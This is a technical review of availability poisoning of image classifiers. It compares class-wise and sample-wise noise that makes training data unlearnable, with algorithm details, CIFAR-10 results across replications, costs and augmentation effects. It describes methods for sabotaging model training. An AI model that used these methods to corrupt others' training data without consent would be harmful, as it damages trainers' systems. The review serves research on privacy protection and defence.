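# Class-wise and sample-wise noise in availability poisoning

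## The two forms of noise and how they are tested

Availability poisoning means altering training data so that models trained on it perform badly on clean (unaltered) data in general. Most of the research is on image classification, where the alteration is a faint layer of noise over each picture. A person can still see that an altered photograph shows a dog, but a neural network trained on thousands of such photographs ends up unable to recognise dogs in pictures without the noise.

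The term "availability poisoning" comes from computer security, which classifies attacks by the system property they violate. The OECD, summarising a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three such properties: availability, integrity and privacy. Availability poisoning leaves the trainer without a usable model. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a backdoor attack also tampers with training data, but the resulting model works normally until a planted trigger appears in an image. Adversarial examples are images with small changes that fool a finished model, and they involve no tampering with training.

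One motive for availability poisoning is sabotage. Developers automatically scrape training images from the web, and Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, warn that this makes it easy for maliciously altered images to slip in. The other motive, and the starting point for most recent papers, is self-protection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, cite a company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without consent. People who add noise to their photos before uploading them hope to make such scraping pointless. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the usual name for these photos, which are correctly labelled images with small added noise meant to make them useless for training. The images must still serve their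 ordinary purpose, such as a selfie used as a profile photo.

Researchers have so far used this protection mainly in laboratory experiments. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys it along with four related families of image protection and reports little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

Because the motives differ, papers disagree on who the attacker is. In work on sabotage, the attacker is whoever adds the noise. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, treat the noise as the defence and any attempt to learn from the noisy images as the attack. They also list other names the field uses for much the same thing, including "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks". To avoid confusion, this report calls whoever adds the noise the poisoner and whoever trains on the data the trainer.

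### What the poisoner can do

The poisoner must leave the labels unchanged, so a picture of a frog keeps the label "frog" and checking the labels reveals nothing. The noise must also stay within a noise budget, the largest change allowed per pixel, which most papers set at 8/255 of the brightness range. Each red, green or blue value runs from 0 to 255 and may move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Huang and colleagues took this figure from work on adversarial examples, where researchers treat changes of that size as invisible to people.

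Budgets vary, and a generous one can make a method look stronger than it is. The same paper allows 16/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet, and some authors limit the overall length of the noise (its L2 norm) instead of the change to any one value. For a small image with 3,072 values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a length of 1 allows a change of about 4.6/255 per value if the noise is spread evenly, but it also allows much larger changes in a few places.

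Once the images are public, the poisoner cannot revise copies that others have made, and the trainer chooses the network, the training settings and any cleaning of the images. In the threat model of *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the trainer has the poisoned images and their labels, but not the clean originals or the noise by itself.

Within these limits the poisoner faces two nested problems. Write f for the network, θ for its weights, δ for the noise and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get further from the correct labels. The poisoner wants the δ that gives

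max over δ of the average L(f(x; θ(δ)), y) on clean test images,

where θ(δ) = the weights that minimize the sum of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training images.

The second line describes the trainer's ordinary training run. The poisoner would have to complete that whole run to test a single candidate δ, so nobody solves the problem exactly for deep networks. Poisoners instead use substitutes that require less computation, two of which recur throughout the literature.

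Error-minimizing noise makes a model's training loss on the image as low as possible. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the remaining error, so the model learns almost nothing from an image with almost no loss. For error-maximizing noise, the poisoner instead searches for noise that makes an already trained model misclassify the image, which produces an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) uses such images, with their original labels, as training data. According to the paper, they work as poisons because the noise contains real, informative features of the wrong class. A network might learn from them to connect features of cats with the label "dog".

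Either kind of noise can serve as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean data. Shortcuts also arise by accident. Yu and colleagues give the example of networks that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail without it. A poisoner adds the shortcut deliberately, as noise too faint to see.

### One pattern per class, or one per image

For a training set of n images in K classes, the poisoner must choose how many different noise patterns to make, regardless of how they compute the noise.

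Class-wise noise is one fixed pattern per class, added unchanged to every image of that class. An image x with label y becomes

x′ = x + δ_y,

and the poisoner needs K patterns in all. Sample-wise noise is a separate pattern for each image. The i-th image becomes

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ,

which takes n patterns.

CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most experiments in this field, shows how much the two forms differ in size. It contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images, 5,000 from each class, and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image, and therefore each noise pattern, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Class-wise noise uses one pattern per class, so the entire training set needs 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 values. Sample-wise noise uses one per image, which takes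 50,000 × 3,072 = 153.6 million values, or 5,000 times as many. At one byte per value, the class-wise noise takes up about 31 kilobytes and the sample-wise noise about 154 megabytes.

The two forms also differ in how plainly the noise reveals the label, and linear classifiers help explain this difference. A linear classifier is one of the simplest classifiers. For each class, it multiplies every input value by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant, then picks the class with the highest score. Data is linearly separable if some linear classifier can sort it into its classes without error. Clean CIFAR-10 images are far from linearly separable. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to them for their 2023 paper, it classified only 53.88% correctly, even on the images used to fit it.

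Without the images, class-wise noise is always linearly separable as long as the ten patterns differ. Choosing the nearest pattern identifies the class, and this rule is linear. The squared distance from a pattern z to δ_k, the pattern for class k, is |z|² − 2z·δ_k + |δ_k|², where the first term is the same for every class and the rest is a weighted sum of z's entries plus a constant. The definition of sample-wise noise does not guarantee linear separability. Whether 50,000 separate patterns are linearly separable into ten classes depends on how the poisoner made them, so it has to be measured.

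Huang and colleagues tested error-minimizing noise in both forms. They described class-wise noise as more efficient to generate and more flexible to use, but more easily exposed, and thought sample-wise noise might have more limited practical value. Yu and colleagues explain that because class-wise noise adds the same pattern to many images, a single leaked original can let the trainer clean all of them. For example, if the trainer obtains the original of one poisoned frog picture, subtracting it from the poisoned version gives δ_frog, which the trainer can then remove from the other 4,999 frog pictures. With sample-wise noise, the same leak lets the trainer clean only that picture. Summaries of the field usually make the stronger claim that class-wise noise is strong but easy to detect, while sample-wise noise is fragile and takes a lot of computation to generate.

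Class-conditional noise falls between class-wise and sample-wise noise. It differs from image to image, but a rule or distribution belonging to the class produces it. For instance, the poisoner may draw each image's noise at random around a class centre, or use one rule per class that yields a different pattern every time. The 2023 paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues counts two such methods as sample-wise because their noise varies between images, although the poisoner needed only ten rules, one per class. A poisoner can also prepare several fixed patterns for each class and choose among them at random. Huang and colleagues remark that such a mixture eventually becomes sample-wise noise as the number of patterns grows.

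### The CIFAR-10 test

In most experiments, researchers poison all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and train a new network on them, usually a ResNet-18, a convolutional image network with 18 layers. They then measure the network's clean test accuracy, the share of the 10,000 unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger poison. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 reaches about 95% (94.95% in Huang and colleagues' experiments), and guessing among the ten equally common classes gives 10%.

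Training recipes differ slightly between papers. Huang and colleagues train for 60 epochs (passes through the training set), while Liu and colleagues train for 100 with other settings and get 92.11% on clean data. A gap of two or three points between results from different papers may therefore be due only to the recipe.

Ordinary training includes data augmentation, which randomly changes each image on every pass. Horizontal flips and random crops are standard. Stronger versions blank out part of the image (Cutout) or blend two images and their labels (Mixup). A poison has to work despite at least flips and crops, because few people would train without them. In one comparison on clean data, Liu and colleagues measured 83.93% accuracy with no augmentation and 91.45% with flips and crops.

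Adversarial training is a countermeasure that takes far more computation. The trainer adds fresh error-maximizing noise to the images throughout training, and the network learns to classify them despite it. This makes faint patterns, including the poisoner's, unreliable for predicting the label. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy even on unpoisoned data. With adversarial noise of up to 8/255, Liu and colleagues' network reached only 80.59% on clean CIFAR-10.

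A trainer can also stop early, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. Final accuracy is the clean test accuracy at the end of training, and peak accuracy is the highest reached at any point during training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argued in 2022 for judging poisons by peak accuracy. One of their error-maximizing poisons reduced final accuracy to 8.15%, but the same network had reached 57.3% earlier in the run, and a trainer who stopped at epoch 8 would have kept most of that accuracy. Trainers often save the version of a model that does best on held-out images, so this can happen even if they don't suspect poisoning. The held-out images need to be clean, however. If the trainer sets aside part of the poisoned data instead, those images also contain the noise, and a network that relies on the noise may score well on them.

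Very low accuracies also need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues distinguish two standards of success in the literature. In some papers the goal is the accuracy of random guessing, and in others it is the lowest accuracy possible. A network that had learned nothing would be right about one time in ten on CIFAR-10, so a score well under 10% shows that it has learned something, perhaps to systematically mistake one class for another. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer the guessing standard. The distinction hardly matters to a saboteur, but it does matter to someone who wants a network to learn nothing from their photographs.

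Poisoning every image is the least realistic part of the test. Huang and colleagues themselves assume a poisoner who controls only some of the data. Yet *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) observes that existing availability attacks assume access to all training samples, and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) still describes perturbing the entire training set as the standard setting. A modest share of clean images changes the outcome considerably. When Yu and colleagues poisoned 90% of CIFAR-10 with three different kinds of noise, ResNet-18 still reached between 85.2% and 85.7% accuracy. It reached 82.6% when trained on the clean tenth alone, so the 45,000 poisoned images added about three points. This result would not satisfy a saboteur, because the model still works, but it is close to what the owner of those images would want.

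## Error-minimizing noise made in both forms

Huang and colleagues used a single algorithm to make error-minimizing noise in both class-wise and sample-wise forms. When the two forms come from different papers' methods, a difference in results could be due to either the form of the noise or the way it was computed. Three later papers repeated their main measurement on CIFAR-10, with rather different results.

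### How the algorithm makes each form

The algorithm uses a source model, a network that the poisoner trains only in order to compute the noise. Huang and colleagues chose a ResNet-18. Write f′ for this model, θ for its weights and ε for the noise budget. The algorithm looks for

min over θ of the average over training images of [ min over δ of L(f′(x + δ; θ), y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε in size.

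Both minimizations lower the same training loss. Clean test accuracy, which the poisoner actually wants to reduce, appears nowhere in the formula. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Add the current noise to the training images and train the source model on them for a few steps (10 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100).
2. Hold the weights fixed and go through the images, adjusting the noise so that the loss falls further.
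3. Measure the source model's error rate on the noisy images. If it is still above a chosen stopping value, go back to step 1.

Huang and colleagues keep the training in step 1 short because they found that effective noise requires it. A likely reason is that a well-trained model already has a low loss on the pictures without the noise, which leaves little for the noise to reduce.

In step 2 each adjustment follows the rule

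x′ ← clip( x′ − α · sign(∇L(f′(x′), y)) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. The rule keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each value by a fixed amount α in the opposite direction. The clip then brings any value outside the noise budget back within it. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of making adversarial examples, except that adversarial attacks move the values to raise the loss. Huang and colleagues set α to a tenth of the budget, or 0.8/255 on CIFAR-10.

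For sample-wise noise, the algorithm takes 20 steps on each image's pattern before moving to the next image. Twenty steps of 0.8/255 add up to 16/255, enough to move a value from one end of the allowed range to the other. The loop ends when the source model's error rate drops below 0.01.

For class-wise noise, the algorithm uses only 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images. For each image, it adds the current class pattern, takes one step, and stores the result as the new class pattern. Huang and colleagues limit this to one step per image so that the pattern does not overfit to any single image. The loop stops when the error rate reaches 0.1, and the finished patterns are then added to all 50,000 images, including the 40,000 not used to make them.

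If the algorithm takes the images one at a time, as in the published pseudocode, each class pattern receives about 1,000 steps per pass, one from each image of its class in the smaller set. A sample-wise pattern receives only 20 steps per pass, all fitted to one image. Each step on a class pattern moves every value up or down by the same amount, so a value drifts in the direction that most images of the class move it.

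The two recipes therefore differ in several settings, as well as in whether images share a pattern. Most of these settings give the sample-wise noise more data, more computation or a stricter stopping rule, so a lead for class-wise noise is hard to attribute to extra effort. In the one variation they tried, Huang and colleagues put still more effort into the sample-wise noise by replacing PGD with another optimization method, L-BFGS, and allowing it 200 steps per image. The resulting noise worked, but slightly less well than the PGD version.

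### Results by dataset and network

Huang and colleagues poisoned whole training sets and trained four networks on each. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent, with sample-wise noise first and class-wise noise second. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers in ten classes, one per digit, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network trained on the poisoned data | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
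|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 35.91 / 23.44 | 29.00 / 16.93 | 17.71 / 7.13 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.22 / 9.05 | 19.93 / 16.42 | 14.81 / 3.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.66 / 8.94 | 18.89 / 13.45 | 12.19 / 3.80 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.25 / 9.10 | 20.25 / 14.71 | 13.71 / 4.75 |

On CIFAR-10, both forms of noise reduce the accuracy of the usual ResNet-18 from about 95% to below 20%, and the gap between them is only 3.5 points. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. A ResNet-18 reaches about 15% there when trained on sample-wise noise and about 4% when trained on class-wise noise.

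SVHN is an exception, because sample-wise noise is slightly stronger there for both ResNets. But all four accuracies are below 10%, so both forms make the data nearly useless for training, and a difference of a point has little practical meaning.

The class-wise lead also varies by network. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it is largest, at about 12 points, for VGG-11, an older design without the shortcut connections between layers that the other three networks have. Huang and colleagues computed all the noise on a ResNet-18, and sample-wise patterns may be more closely fitted to the model that produced them. There is little support for this idea on CIFAR-100, where the gaps for VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are almost equal.

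On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 12.20% accuracy with sample-wise noise and 2.70% with class-wise noise, but the sample-wise runs used less training data. To save computation, Huang and colleagues cut the training set for those runs to a fifth of its size, or about 26,000 images based on the 129,395 that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues count in the 100-class subset in their 2023 paper. The clean baselines therefore differ, at 60.42% for the sample-wise runs and 76.52% for the class-wise runs. The sample-wise poison leaves about 20% of its baseline accuracy and the class-wise poison about 3.5%. Class-wise noise lowered accuracy more, as it did on CIFAR-100, but the size of the gap is unreliable because the amount of data changed along with the form of noise.

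Huang and colleagues also poisoned a single class, the birds of CIFAR-10, and left the other nine clean. This is closer to what someone protecting their own pictures would do. Both forms of noise made the network fail on clean bird pictures without much effect on the other classes. Class-wise noise again worked better, causing the network to put almost every bird in some other class.

Both forms of noise lose nearly all their effect once a fifth of the training data is clean. ResNet-18 then reaches 86.85% accuracy with sample-wise noise and 87.23% with class-wise noise, compared with 84.30% when it trains on the clean fifth alone.

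### Error-maximizing noise and random noise

Huang and colleagues ran the same comparison with two other kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. For random noise, they drew each value independently from within the budget, once per image or once per class. For sample-wise error-maximizing noise, they attacked a trained ResNet-18 with 20 steps of PGD per image. For the class-wise version, they used an existing procedure that finds one pattern that can fool a model on many images.

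Random and error-maximizing noise did little harm in sample-wise form. In class-wise form, both stopped the network from learning anything useful after about the fifteenth epoch. A trainer could still get around the random class-wise noise by stopping at that point, and accuracy with the error-maximizing class-wise noise peaked at about 50%. Error-minimizing noise kept accuracy under 23% throughout training in both forms, and it was the only sample-wise noise in the study that worked.

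Huang and colleagues attributed these results to the link between noise and label. A class-wise pattern is an explicit clue to the label, so the network learns the pattern instead of the picture. They saw no such clue in sample-wise noise and thought it worked through the low loss alone. Later measurements found class structure hidden in the sample-wise patterns too, which weakens their explanation of sample-wise noise.

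Sample-wise error-maximizing noise had failed because it was not optimized enough. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl and colleagues used 250 attack steps per image instead of 20 and lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, which is lower than Huang and colleagues achieved with either form of error-minimizing noise.

The attacks differed in more than the number of steps, because Fowl and colleagues' strongest version is targeted, meaning it pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) varied the number of steps within targeted attacks, using Fowl and colleagues' code. Final accuracy was 61.84% with 10 steps, 11.59% with 100 and 8.15% with 250. They made the two shorter versions on a ResNet-50 and the longest on a ResNet-18, so the 250-step result is not strictly comparable. The 10-step and 100-step versions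 did share a source model, and the drop between them is large enough to explain why a 20-step attack looked harmless. A weak result for one form of noise may only mean that nobody has optimized it well yet.

### Four measurements of the CIFAR-10 gap

People often quote 19.93% and 16.42% as the strength of the two forms. Other groups measured the same quantity with ResNet-18 and found gaps between the two forms ranging from almost nothing to nearly 14 points. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) found the widest gap, and Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) found the narrowest, in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. All figures in the table are final accuracies in per cent.

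| Measurement | Noise | Training | Sample-wise | Class-wise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | original | 60 epochs, learning rate from 0.025, falling smoothly | 19.93 | 16.42 | 3.51 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2022 | remade with Huang's code | 100 epochs, from 0.1, cut tenfold at epoch 50 | 32.83 | 19.19 | 13.64 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | published version | 60 epochs, from 0.1, falling smoothly | 24.56 | 14.49 | 10.07 |
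| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | newly generated | 100 epochs, from 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 75 and 90 | 10.09 | 10.01 | 0.08 |

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, is one possible cause of the spread. Zhu and colleagues trained on the same poisoned images with starting rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and recorded the highest clean test accuracy reached in any of the four runs. It was 40.80% for sample-wise noise, about 31 points above the final figure in the table, and 49.03% for class-wise noise. The three later measurements all started at 0.1, so the starting rate could help explain why they differ from the original, but not why they differ from one another.

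When training ends is another possible explanation. In the 2022 run with class-wise noise, accuracy peaked at 33.22% and finished at 19.19%, so a different training schedule could have produced a very different result. Accuracy in the sample-wise run stayed close to its peak of 33.77%. Most of that paper's 13.6-point gap therefore comes from how much each network's accuracy fell after its best epoch.

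Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say the source model for most of their 2022 poisons was a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. If this applies to their error-minimizing noise, their method departs from the original algorithm, which trains the source model on noisy images and only briefly between noise updates. A model that already classifies the images correctly would leave less loss for the noise to remove, so the noise might be weaker. But their description may be loose, since it also covers random patterns, which need no source model.

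On CIFAR-10, a network that puts every clean picture into the same class scores exactly 10%. Both of Zhu and colleagues' results are within a tenth of a point of that, so final accuracy can't be used to tell which poison is stronger. Their CIFAR-100 runs also ended near the level of guessing, at 1.00% for sample-wise noise and 0.75% for class-wise noise. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2023 paper, where neither form reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to the level of guessing, the CIFAR-100 figures were 8.11% and 1.72%.

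Class-wise noise is clearly ahead on final accuracy in three of the four measurements and tied in the fourth. None of the measurements includes a spread over repeated runs, so the amount of variation due to chance is unknown.

Class-wise noise looks less effective when judged by peak accuracy. The 2022 peaks of 33.77% and 33.22% are practically equal. When Zhu and colleagues searched over learning rates on CIFAR-10, class-wise noise had a higher peak than sample-wise noise for all five networks, making it the weaker poison. The difference ranged from about half a point for DenseNet-121 to eight points for ResNet-18. Results on their other datasets were mostly the reverse. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, class-wise noise had the lower peak for all three networks.

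To reach these peaks, a trainer has to try unusually low learning rates and have clean images to identify the best epoch. Zhu and colleagues report that a starting rate of 0.0001 gave much higher peaks than 0.01, although it was too low for a network to learn clean CIFAR-10 properly. Still, neither of the two replications that tracked peak accuracy reproduced Huang and colleagues' finding that error-minimizing noise keeps accuracy under 23% throughout training.

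The two groups that tested a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, disagree about which form is stronger. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 25.39% with sample-wise noise and 12.19% with class-wise noise. Zhu and colleagues measured 10.35% with sample-wise noise and 26.22% with class-wise noise. Evidently, neither form of error-minimizing noise is stronger for every network and recipe.

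In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested how much poisoned networks had learned beyond what their test accuracy showed. They froze every layer except the last, retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images, and took the best result from any epoch of the poisoned training. On CIFAR-10, this procedure gave 35.97% accuracy with an untrained network, 39.56% after training on sample-wise noise, and 34.09% after training on class-wise noise. The class-wise poison therefore left the inner layers slightly less useful than random ones.

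Class-wise noise also gave lower test accuracy in the six other comparisons, three with other networks and three with other datasets. This is the most consistent evidence that it does more damage, and early stopping does not explain the difference, because the results come from the best epoch. Many of the margins are modest, however. They are about 4.7 to 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 and about half a point on the ImageNet subset.

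### What each form costs to make

Huang and colleagues report that poisoning CIFAR-10 takes roughly 60% of an ordinary training run with sample-wise noise and 10% with class-wise noise. Zhu and colleagues report about 90 and 15 minutes, respectively, on a single NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. The ratio is six to one in both cases, which makes this the best-replicated difference between the forms.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the shorter time for class-wise noise to there being far fewer classes than images. This can only be part of the reason, because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 times as many images as classes and the time differs only sixfold. Both versions also have to compute gradients on images and train the source model. With the settings described above, one pass over the noise takes a million gradient computations for sample-wise noise (50,000 images with 20 steps each) and 10,000 for class-wise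 noise. The time differs by much less than this factor of 100, presumably because model training takes up part of it and the two versions may not go through the loop equally often.

Part of the saving also comes from settings the poisoner could change, since sample-wise noise does not require 20 steps or an error rate below 0.01. But each image needs its own pattern, so the poisoner cannot make noise from a fifth of the data and apply it to the rest.

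Only some sample-wise methods are slow. Zhu and colleagues timed two others that make a separate pattern for each image. Neural tangent generalization attacks, which use a mathematical approximation of how wide networks learn, took about 10 hours. Robust error-minimizing noise, designed to survive adversarial training, took about 50 hours. Sample-wise methods range from an hour and a half to two days, a far larger difference than that between the two forms of Huang and colleagues' noise. Generating their sample-wise noise takes less time than training one network on the data it protects.

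### Data augmentation

The two forms differ most when the trainer uses stronger augmentation. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 with four methods beyond the usual flips and crops: Mixup, Cutout, CutMix and Fast AutoAugment. Cutout blanked a square 16 pixels wide. CutMix replaced a region of one image with a region of another and mixed the labels to match. Fast AutoAugment applied a fixed set of changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation, along with cutouts.

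| Augmentation | Sample-wise (%) | Class-wise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 19.93 | 16.42 |
| Cutout | 19.30 | 14.62 |
| CutMix | 22.40 | 16.19 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70 | 22.89 |
| Mixup | 58.51 | 17.63 |

Cutout and CutMix hardly affect either form of noise. Mixup nearly triples the accuracy of a network trained on sample-wise noise, but adds only about one point with class-wise noise. Fast AutoAugment raises accuracy with both forms, but much more with sample-wise noise.

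Class-wise patterns may survive Mixup because it blends patterns and labels in the same proportions. If the trainer blends 70% of a cat picture with 30% of a truck picture, the result contains 70% of the cat pattern and 30% of the truck pattern. Its label is the same blend of "cat" and "truck", so the patterns still match the label exactly. The algorithm fitted each sample-wise pattern to a single picture, however, and Mixup weakens that pattern and blends in another picture, which may be enough to spoil its effect. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

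"Fragile" is a reasonable description of sample-wise noise here, although 58.51% accuracy is still 36 points below what the network reaches on clean data. Mixup only partly reverses the damage. Adversarial training recovers far more accuracy against both forms of noise.

*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for error-minimizing noise, which it classifies as class-wise: 20.63% with Cutout, 26.19% with CutMix and 32.83% with Mixup. The Mixup figure is nearly twice the class-wise result in the table above, but far below the sample-wise one. The baseline without these augmentations is also different, at 10.16%, and another comparison in the same paper gives 16.42% for this noise on ResNet-18. Class-wise noise is probably robust to Mixup, but less so than the original experiment suggested.

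### Two patterns per class, and patterns that move

Huang and colleagues also tested using more than one pattern per class, because different people might protect their photos with different noise, or a set of patterns might become known and need replacing. They ran the class-wise algorithm twice to get two sets of ten patterns, then picked one of the two sets at random for each CIFAR-10 image.

A mixture of two class-wise sets, with twenty patterns in total, was weaker than either a single set or sample-wise noise, which has 50,000 patterns. ResNet-18 reached 25.41% with the mixture, compared with 16.42% for a single set and 19.93% for sample-wise noise. With Fast AutoAugment it reached 56.20%, compared with 22.89% and 42.70%. If the mixture turned gradually into sample-wise noise as sets were added, two sets should have been only slightly weaker than one.

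One difference is that the sample-wise algorithm computes all its patterns together against one source model, while the two class-wise sets came from independent runs. The strength of a poison therefore depends on how well its patterns work together as well as how many there are, and a poisoner who optimized two sets jointly might do better. Huang and colleagues tried only this one mixture of class-wise sets, so the effect of adding a third or tenth set is unclear.

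Adding random noise to a single set of class patterns had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy slightly to 14.94%. Against Fast AutoAugment, accuracy was 30.40%, so the combination was weaker than the class patterns alone but much stronger than the two mixed sets. If the random noise differed for each image, the class pattern still worked even though no two poisoned images had exactly the same noise. Without clipping, the combined noise could also reach 16/255, twice the usual budget, which might account for the slightly lower accuracy.

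A further experiment kept one pattern per class but made it smaller than the image and placed it at a random position in each picture. The noise then differs between images of a class even though the poisoner stores only ten patterns. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which covers a quarter of the picture, still held ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.19%, about as strong an effect as full sample-wise noise. With Fast AutoAugment, accuracy was 36.69%, again a little better for the poisoner than the 42.70% for sample-wise noise. At 8 by 8 pixels the poison mostly failed, and accuracy rose to 87.23%. A larger patch was not always stronger, however, since accuracy was 26.42% with a 24 by 24 patch, higher than with the 16 by 16 one.

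A class pattern therefore does not have to repeat exactly the same values in the same place to work. In each successful variant, all images of a class share a recognisable element.

### The forms used in recent methods

Two methods from 2025 and 2026 compute noise from individual images, for different reasons. Two methods are too few to show which form is now usual, but they are relevant to the supposed weaknesses of sample-wise noise.

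*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents noise designed to do harm even when the trainer also has clean data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a given distribution of images and labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from how mixed the labels are among each image's neighbours in a ResNet-18's internal representation. They then move each image, within a budget of 8/255, in the direction that makes its class harder to tell from those neighbours. They do not discuss the choice between class-wise and sample-wise noise, but their objective leads naturally to a separate pattern per image, since every image has different neighbours.

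With all of CIFAR-10 poisoned, their method leaves ResNet-18 at 28.12% accuracy, a weaker effect than the 20.50% they measured for Huang and colleagues' noise. With half the data poisoned, their method is stronger. Training on the clean half alone gives 91.16%. Adding a half poisoned with the new noise lowers this to 69.68%, while adding a half poisoned with Huang and colleagues' noise raises it to 92.51%. The model is therefore worse than if the trainer had left out the images poisoned with the new noise. Huang and colleagues' noise did not have this effect in either form when they mixed it with clean data.

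Cai and colleagues found that a trainer could weaken many existing poisons with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from the images, so they designed noise that works in both fine and coarse detail. They train a small generator network that takes an image and outputs the noise for it. They call the method class-wise, but the generator receives no label and can give every image a different pattern, so the method is sample-wise by the definitions used here.

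The labels "class-wise" and "sample-wise" need checking in other papers too. Cai and colleagues classify Yu and colleagues' linearly separable noise as class-wise because images of a class share similar patterns, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2023 paper classifies it as sample-wise.

The generator's noise limits ResNet-18 to 9.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 14.35% when the trainer uses Mixup. Under Mixup, Huang and colleagues' class-wise noise allowed 17.63%, and their sample-wise noise allowed about 44 points more than the generator's. The sensitivity to Mixup therefore comes from how Huang and colleagues made their per-image noise, and other methods can avoid it.

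A generator also changes how long the noise takes to make. Cai and colleagues report training for 50 epochs at 21.24 seconds each, or about 18 minutes on an NVIDIA L40S card. Producing the noise for all 50,000 images then takes a fraction of a second. Zhu and colleagues, using a different card, needed about 15 minutes to make ten class patterns.

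## Random patterns, one per class, with no optimization

A poisoner can also make ten class patterns without training a network or looking at any images. Huang and colleagues found that random noise ruins training only when it is class-wise. Sample-wise noise is just as random, so the damage must come from repeating the same pattern across a class. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared different kinds of random class pattern. Their best one takes 120 coin tosses to make, and in their experiments it lowered accuracy more than class-wise error-minimizing noise did.

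### How to generate the patterns

For "regions" noise, the poisoner divides the 32 by 32 image into square blocks and generates one pattern per class. In each block, red, green and blue each independently rise or fall by 8/255 across the whole block, with equal probability. Four regions give blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, while 1,024 regions make every pixel its own block, so the pattern looks like static.

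This static differs slightly from the random noise used by Huang and colleagues, who drew each value uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. The static moves every value by the full 8/255, so its average squared change is three times as large.

Low-frequency noise consists of smooth waves of colour. The poisoner draws random weights for the n × n slowest waves in each colour channel and sets the weights of all faster waves to zero. An inverse discrete cosine transform then adds up the weighted waves to produce the noise, which changes from broad, soft patches to finer detail as n increases.

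Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose these designs because earlier research suggested that convolutional networks favour local features and low-frequency patterns. They hoped networks would learn such noise quickly.

A class pattern can be made with very few coin tosses, so it can contain very little information. With 1,024 regions, each class takes 3,072 tosses, but with four regions it takes only 12, or 120 for all ten classes of CIFAR-10. With one region, three tosses allow only eight tints, so at least two of the ten classes must share one. Two regions allow 64 patterns, and there is still about an even chance that at least two classes get the same one.

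### Peak and final accuracy

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each poison for 100 epochs. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Pattern | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 region | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 2 regions | 34.96 | 31.14 |
| 4 regions | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 regions | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 regions | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 128 regions | 44.26 | 12.22 |
| 1,024 regions | 66.58 | 11.64 |
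| 2×2 low-frequency | 53.51 | 45.36 |
| 3×3 low-frequency | 43.36 | 42.71 |
| 4×4 low-frequency | 48.59 | 48.59 |
| 5×5 low-frequency | 47.16 | 29.12 |
| 6×6 low-frequency | 51.04 | 39.40 |
| 7×7 low-frequency | 53.72 | 32.74 |
| 8×8 low-frequency | 75.96 | 41.54 |

Four-region and 1,024-region noise reduce final accuracy equally, to near chance, but peak accuracy during training is 42 points higher with 1,024 regions. A trainer who stops at the right epoch therefore gets a fairly useful classifier from images with 1,024-region noise, but not from images with four-region noise.

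The four-region pattern had the lowest peak of all 25 poisons in the study. It also beat class-wise error-minimizing noise by about 9 points at the peak and 8 at the end of training.

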